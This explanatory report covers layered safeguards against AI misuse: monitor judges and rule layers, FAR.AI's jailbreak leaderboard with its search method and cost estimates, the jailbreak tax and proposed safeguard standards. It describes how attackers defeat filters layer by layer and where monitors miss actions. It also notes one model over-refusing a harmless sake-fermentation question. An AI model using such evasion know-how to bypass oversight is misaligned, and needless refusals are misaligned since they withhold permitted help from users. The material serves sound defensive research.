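DeepSeek's errors were correlated with those of the Claude models and GPT-5.5 about as strongly as the Claude models' errors were with one another, so using a judge from another company is a poor substitute for using one with a different method. The low correlation between Anthropic's activation probe and its external classifier fits this pattern, since the probe reads the main model's internal state and the classifier reads text.

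Yang also compared adding a fourth judge to three judges with adding the rule layer instead, counting an action as missed if the filters only referred it to a human. Depending on the original three, a fourth judge caught 0 to 13 of the actions they had missed, while the rule layer caught 17 to 28.

Each layer still has to detect attacks reliably. The rule layer missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services and other subjects that its patterns did not cover. Adding patterns for cloud services cut its overall miss rate by a fifth, but the stack caught no more actions because the judges already caught those that the new patterns detected. Developers should therefore test a proposed improvement to one layer on the attacks that the other layers miss.

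Yang's results do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. On another team's collection of risky code, where every layer missed most cases, the overlap between the rule layer's misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Yang also did not test adaptive attacks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, then work on wording that misleads the judge. Attackers can defeat layers one at a time like this if the system reveals which layer blocked a request.

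## FAR.AI's comparison of four deployed systems

Alotaibi and Ahmed could attack each safeguard separately because they had built the stack themselves. With a commercial system, an outsider can only send prompts and examine what comes back. FAR.AI compared four guarded models this way in the summer of 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

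FAR.AI published the results in July as the AI Security Leaderboard, which ranks systems by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI explains that developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their previous model. This can show that a company's safeguards have improved, but not whether they are better than a competitor's.

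### How the test worked

FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreak techniques, some published and some its own adaptations, and combined them into 1,500 attack templates, called variants. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random from hundreds of millions of possible combinations, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. All the variants were static, meaning they did not change in response to the system's answers, though they could include a scripted follow-up message.

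The variants carried 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half state a harmful purpose. The rest ask, without giving a purpose, for technical information that has little legitimate use. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open model to write most of the requests and three other open models to rate the technical ones, because commercial models often refused to rate them. Two outside specialists then reviewed each technical request. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industry uses similar methods.

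Running every variant on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per system, so FAR.AI narrowed the field in three stages:

1. Try all 1,500 variants on 8 requests from each domain. Keep a variant for a domain if it gets harmful answers to at least 4.
2. Try the remaining variants on 24 new requests from that domain, and keep those that succeed on at least half.
3. Try what is left on all 72 requests. A variant that succeeds on at least 75% of them, or 54, counts as a universal jailbreak for that system and domain.

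A smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded each answer from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and what share of a checklist of harmful details it contained. To count as a successful jailbreak, an answer had to score at least 0.75 on the first two and 0.5 on the checklist. FAR.AI built the checklists much as Anthropic had for its bug bounty, but counted only harmful details, so an answer could not pass as a jailbreak by offering general safety advice.

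### Two systems held and two broke

All four systems refused almost every request sent without a jailbreak, and large differences between them appeared only under attack. FAR.AI sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if any attempt succeeded. No system answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

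| System | Universal jailbreaks, random variants | Universal jailbreaks, expert's variants | Headline cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

FAR.AI judged each domain separately, so a variant that worked in several domains presumably counts more than once. The variants the expert chose produced about 26 times as many universal jailbreaks per variant tried as random ones did against Gemini, and 12 times as many against Grok. The expert's variants were also more likely to work in several domains. Random search therefore understates what a skilled attacker could do, even one who never adapts to the system's replies.

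Stating a harmful purpose openly made surprisingly little difference once a jailbreak was in place. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, suggested that developers may not bother to defend against stated intent because an attacker can rephrase the request. He also thought they might be missing an easy improvement, since a harmful purpose is harder to hide over a long project than in a single question.

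The security company F5 (2026) also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own August index, which supports the top and bottom of FAR.AI's ranking.

### How FAR.AI estimated the costs

The simplest measure of cost divides the amount spent attacking a system by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The headline figures of $58 and $278 appear to be such averages, because FAR.AI's more refined estimates are higher in every domain. An average can make a system look weaker than it is if most of the jailbreaks are near-copies, because an attacker is less likely to find one idea by chance than any of several unrelated ones.

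The refined estimate assumes an attacker who tests variants one at a time, in random order. Each variant gets a quick test on 8 requests. If it succeeds on at least half, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, which is enough to be reasonably confident that a variant clears the 75% threshold. The expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is

cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*n*/*W*) × *R*

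Here *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of variants that pass the quick test, and *n* is the number of variants. *W* is the number of variants expected to pass both tests. *R* corrects for near-copies. It is 1 if the successful variants are all different and rises as they become more alike.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 100 of 1,000 variants pass the quick test, 20 of those would pass both tests, and *R* is 2. The attacker spends an average of 87.5 cents on each variant and expects to try 50 of them. The correction doubles the total to about $88.

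| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $307 | $102 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $393 | $136 |
| Explosives | $316 | $164 |
| Cybersecurity | $581 | $206 |

FAR.AI's announcement lists cybersecurity as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 to jailbreak, but in the refined estimates it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The ranking probably changed because many of Grok's cybersecurity jailbreaks resembled one another. The announcement also describes a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on any system, and Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that the broadest one covered four domains.

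The formula gives no answer for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because *W* is zero if nothing works. FAR.AI used a statistical limit instead. If a share *q* of all possible variants worked, the chance that *n* random ones would all fail is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fraction *q* of the variants work, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After 1,500 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 0.2% of the variants work, which means an attacker would need at least 500 attempts on average. FAR.AI estimates that such a search would cost $14,200 or more.

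That figure is a lower bound because the search ended without a success. The real cost could be far higher, or no universal jailbreak of this kind may exist. FAR.AI gives the same figure wherever it found none, including for biology on Gemini and Grok, so the figure reflects how far FAR.AI searched and can't be used to tell whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. The bound also applies only to attackers who use the same techniques, and someone with a better method might spend less.

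The size of the cost gap between systems depends on the measure. FAR.AI reports that costs varied more than a hundredfold. By the median of the refined estimates across the five domains, the two stronger systems cost at least 87 times as much to break as Grok ($164) and at least 36 times as much as Gemini ($393). The ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. It stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried, although skipping the quick test would raise an attacker's cost for Gemini in cybersecurity from $581 to about $6,200.

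The estimates cover only the fees for using each model, not the attacker's time or the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's tests, Davies instead measures effort in time. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted jailbreaks.

### How reliable the grading was

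FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand to check the automatic grader. The grader's labels matched the human ones on 89.0% of the answers. It counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks, so its errors mostly made systems look safer than they were.

The human and the grader agreed on 86.0% of answers at first. The reviewers then rechecked the 84 disagreements without seeing either verdict and changed 18 of the labels. They did not recheck answers on which both had agreed, so this step could only raise the agreement rate.

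The missed jailbreaks matter because a variant had to score 75% to count as universal. If the grader missed 23.6% of successes evenly, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that score. In biology, the grader missed a third of the true jailbreaks, so under the same assumption even a variant that always worked would score about 67%. The misses cannot have been spread that evenly, because the same calculation would rule out the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found for explosives. A strong jailbreak probably produces fuller answers, which are easier to recognise. Still, the missed jailbreaks make the absence of universal jailbreaks for biology on Gemini and Grok weaker evidence of safety.

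All the true jailbreaks in the hand-labelled sample came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and an older Grok model. The 200 answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models contained none, so the sample gives no estimate of how often the grader would miss a jailbreak on those systems. FAR.AI argues that such errors do not change the comparison. That seems right for the gap between the two pairs of systems, since one pair had hundreds of jailbreaks and the other had none.

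FAR.AI did not directly check whether the answers were accurate. The labellers were experts in jailbreaks, not weapons. They looked for specific, consistent instructions that a specialist could assess, but no specialist did so. The test also did not measure how much the answers would help an attacker who already had a search engine and textbooks.

### Whether a jailbroken model keeps its abilities

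An answer obtained through a jailbreak may be worse than one the model would give freely. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and early evidence suggested that it could be large. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution about an ETH Zurich experiment in which researchers trained models to refuse mathematics questions and then jailbroke them, and accuracy fell by up to 92%. Claude Opus 4 also lost much of its accuracy in Anthropic's tests of disguised requests and answers.

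More recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that the tax shrinks as models improve. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. They tried ten ways of asking for the answers and kept the best score for each jailbreak, to avoid underestimating an attacker. If *A* is a model's accuracy without a jailbreak and *J* its accuracy with one, the tax is

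(*A* − *J*) / *A*

The average was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise the question, because stronger models can understand disguised questions that weaker models often cannot. The tax was also higher for questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, the hard science questions that Anthropic had also used in its earlier tests, but 12.0% on a biology set that mostly tests recall. For a jailbreak developed through automated adaptive search, the tax on Opus 4.6 was only 2%.

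Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when they argue that it is safe to release. The evidence is strongest for short factual questions. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut performance by 40% on average.

FAR.AI cites this work as a reason to take its jailbreaks seriously, even though FAR.AI did not check the answers for accuracy. The inference is reasonable, but the experiment covered only Claude models, while the systems FAR.AI broke were Gemini and Grok. Gleave said the answers looked capable, but for most of the systems, FAR.AI had no version without refusal training for comparison.

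### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because each one requires a new search against the live system, which is practical for a few prompts but not for thousands of combinations of variants and requests. Adaptive search can still defeat strong systems, as AISI showed by finding universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its tests.

Static attacks can also be a poor guide to how systems compare under adaptive ones. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with iterative ones on 15 commercial models. The iterative attacks raised the success rate from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4. The rate rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and fell for three Amazon models.

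Reasoning settings can also affect how well a model resists attacks. In Cisco's tests, switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of iterative attacks by 45 points. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, which probably made them harder to break. Users who choose a faster setting may therefore have less protection than the leaderboard suggests.

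FAR.AI presents the test as a minimum requirement. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards lists attacks that any leading model should withstand, all of which have known defences that other developers already use. A system that fails is behind current practice, but passing does not rule out that a system is insecure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems or use it to decide which models to test further.

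The standard also does not penalize false refusals, so a system could earn a perfect score from FAR.AI by refusing everything. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as a biology request and passed him to a less capable model, though one anecdote does not show how often this happens. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that accounts for false refusals. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to the former.

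### Filters or training

FAR.AI tested whole systems from outside, so its ranking cannot show how much of the difference comes from filters rather than training. For requests sent without jailbreaks, it also recorded how often a system rejected them before the model began to write, which gives a small clue. The table averages the results for openly harmful and technical requests.

| System | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cybersecurity |
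|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 39% | 82% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 90% | 11% | 8% | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Biology was the only domain in which Gemini and Grok rejected most requests in advance, and the only one in which neither had a universal jailbreak. This suggests that filtering prompts helped. But GPT-5.6 Sol also had no universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, nuclear materials or explosives, even though it rejected few of those requests in advance. Its protection there must have come from the model's own refusals or from later checks, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. The rejection rates are also for plain requests, and a jailbreak may get past a filter that stops the plain version.

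Gleave attributes the strong results in biology to developers having started there. He estimates that safeguards need about a year of testing and revision before they work well in a product. He also thinks safe and dangerous requests are easier to tell apart in biology than in chemistry, where the manufacturing knowledge relevant to weapons also has many ordinary uses. If he is right, Google and SpaceXAI know how to build stronger safeguards but had not yet extended them to the other domains.

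### The case for layered defence

FAR.AI recommends defence in depth and makes five recommendations to developers:

- Monitor the model's reasoning.
- Monitor the model's activations.
- Put independent filters on prompts and answers. They should understand common encodings and take earlier messages into account.
- Strengthen the instruction hierarchy, so that a user cannot switch off safety rules or authorise forbidden content.
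- Test combinations of jailbreaks, including attacks spread over several messages or languages, and add newly discovered ones to later tests.

FAR.AI drew these from defences that developers have described publicly and from its own red-teaming work. The comparison did not test any of them, and its support for layering is circumstantial. The two systems that resisted the attacks come from companies that had spent more than a year improving layered safeguards, but those companies may also differ from the others in their refusal training or in how many false refusals they accept. FAR.AI says the weaknesses it found are fixable because each belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence. Confirming this would require adding the defences to Gemini or Grok and repeating the attacks.

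Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that he would rather have a few strong defences than many weak ones. He thinks almost any single layer, done well, might catch 80% or more of attacks, but further layers add less because they tend to miss the same ones. If he could have only one, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and answers, because harmful plans tend to appear in the reasoning of even jailbroken models. His second choice would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse, which also gives the monitor more to read. Both depend on models continuing to produce visible reasoning.

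He is more doubtful about activation probes, because an attack that manipulates the main model's activations could defeat both the model and the probe. Anthropic found that its probe complemented a separate classifier well, but it compared them on static attacks, so the result does not rule out this failure.

### Newer models and open ones

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard as developers released new models. In November 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still gave results only for the original four systems, although OpenAI and Google had released newer models.

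Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers some of the successors. It reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

If attempts were independent, at least one of ten attempts at chemical misuse would succeed about 13% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% against Gemini 4 Neon, so Google's model is still easier to break than OpenAI's. These rates cannot show whether the gap has narrowed since July, because FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in a domain, while Gray Swan counts single successes.

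The leaderboard also leaves out open-weight models, for which FAR.AI is still developing a fair standard. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attacks on one of these models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Gleave said FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open model.

This complicates FAR.AI's argument that overall security depends on the weakest model an attacker can reach. Better safeguards on Gemini and Grok would stop only attackers who need abilities that open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro lack.

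### Proposals for a common standard

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations under four principles. The table compares them with FAR.AI's test.

| Principle | What GovAI recommends | What FAR.AI's test covers |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across companies | Report results on shared benchmarks by type of biological risk, with false refusals. Report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how the model then performs. | Compares systems and the cost of bypassing them, but not false refusals or the accuracy of jailbroken answers |
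| Conditions of use | Assess each major version of a service, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. | Direct access through each developer's programming interface only |
| Changing safeguards | Specify how requirements tighten as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse. Reassess the safeguards after new findings. | FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defences change |
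| Legitimate science | Give vetted researchers wider access, with extra oversight if the model's own restrictions are relaxed. | Not covered |

GovAI also sketches a way to combine such results into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a service is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. The levels would also reflect access controls and monitoring after release, which FAR.AI's test mostly leaves out.

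The proposal covers only biology, and FAR.AI's results show a drawback of that choice. A standard that counted only universal jailbreaks for biology would have rated all four systems equally, because FAR.AI found none in any of them. The weaknesses in Gemini and Grok were all in other domains.

Developers also disagree about how serious a given jailbreak is. Gleave said that one company may treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency while another replies that a fix is not on its roadmap. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common severity scale that grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how wide a range of requests it works on and how easy it is to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to CVSS, which security teams use to score software flaws. FAR.AI's count gives every universal jailbreak the same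 weight, but the scale could distinguish one that yields vague instructions from one that gives an attacker the model's full ability.
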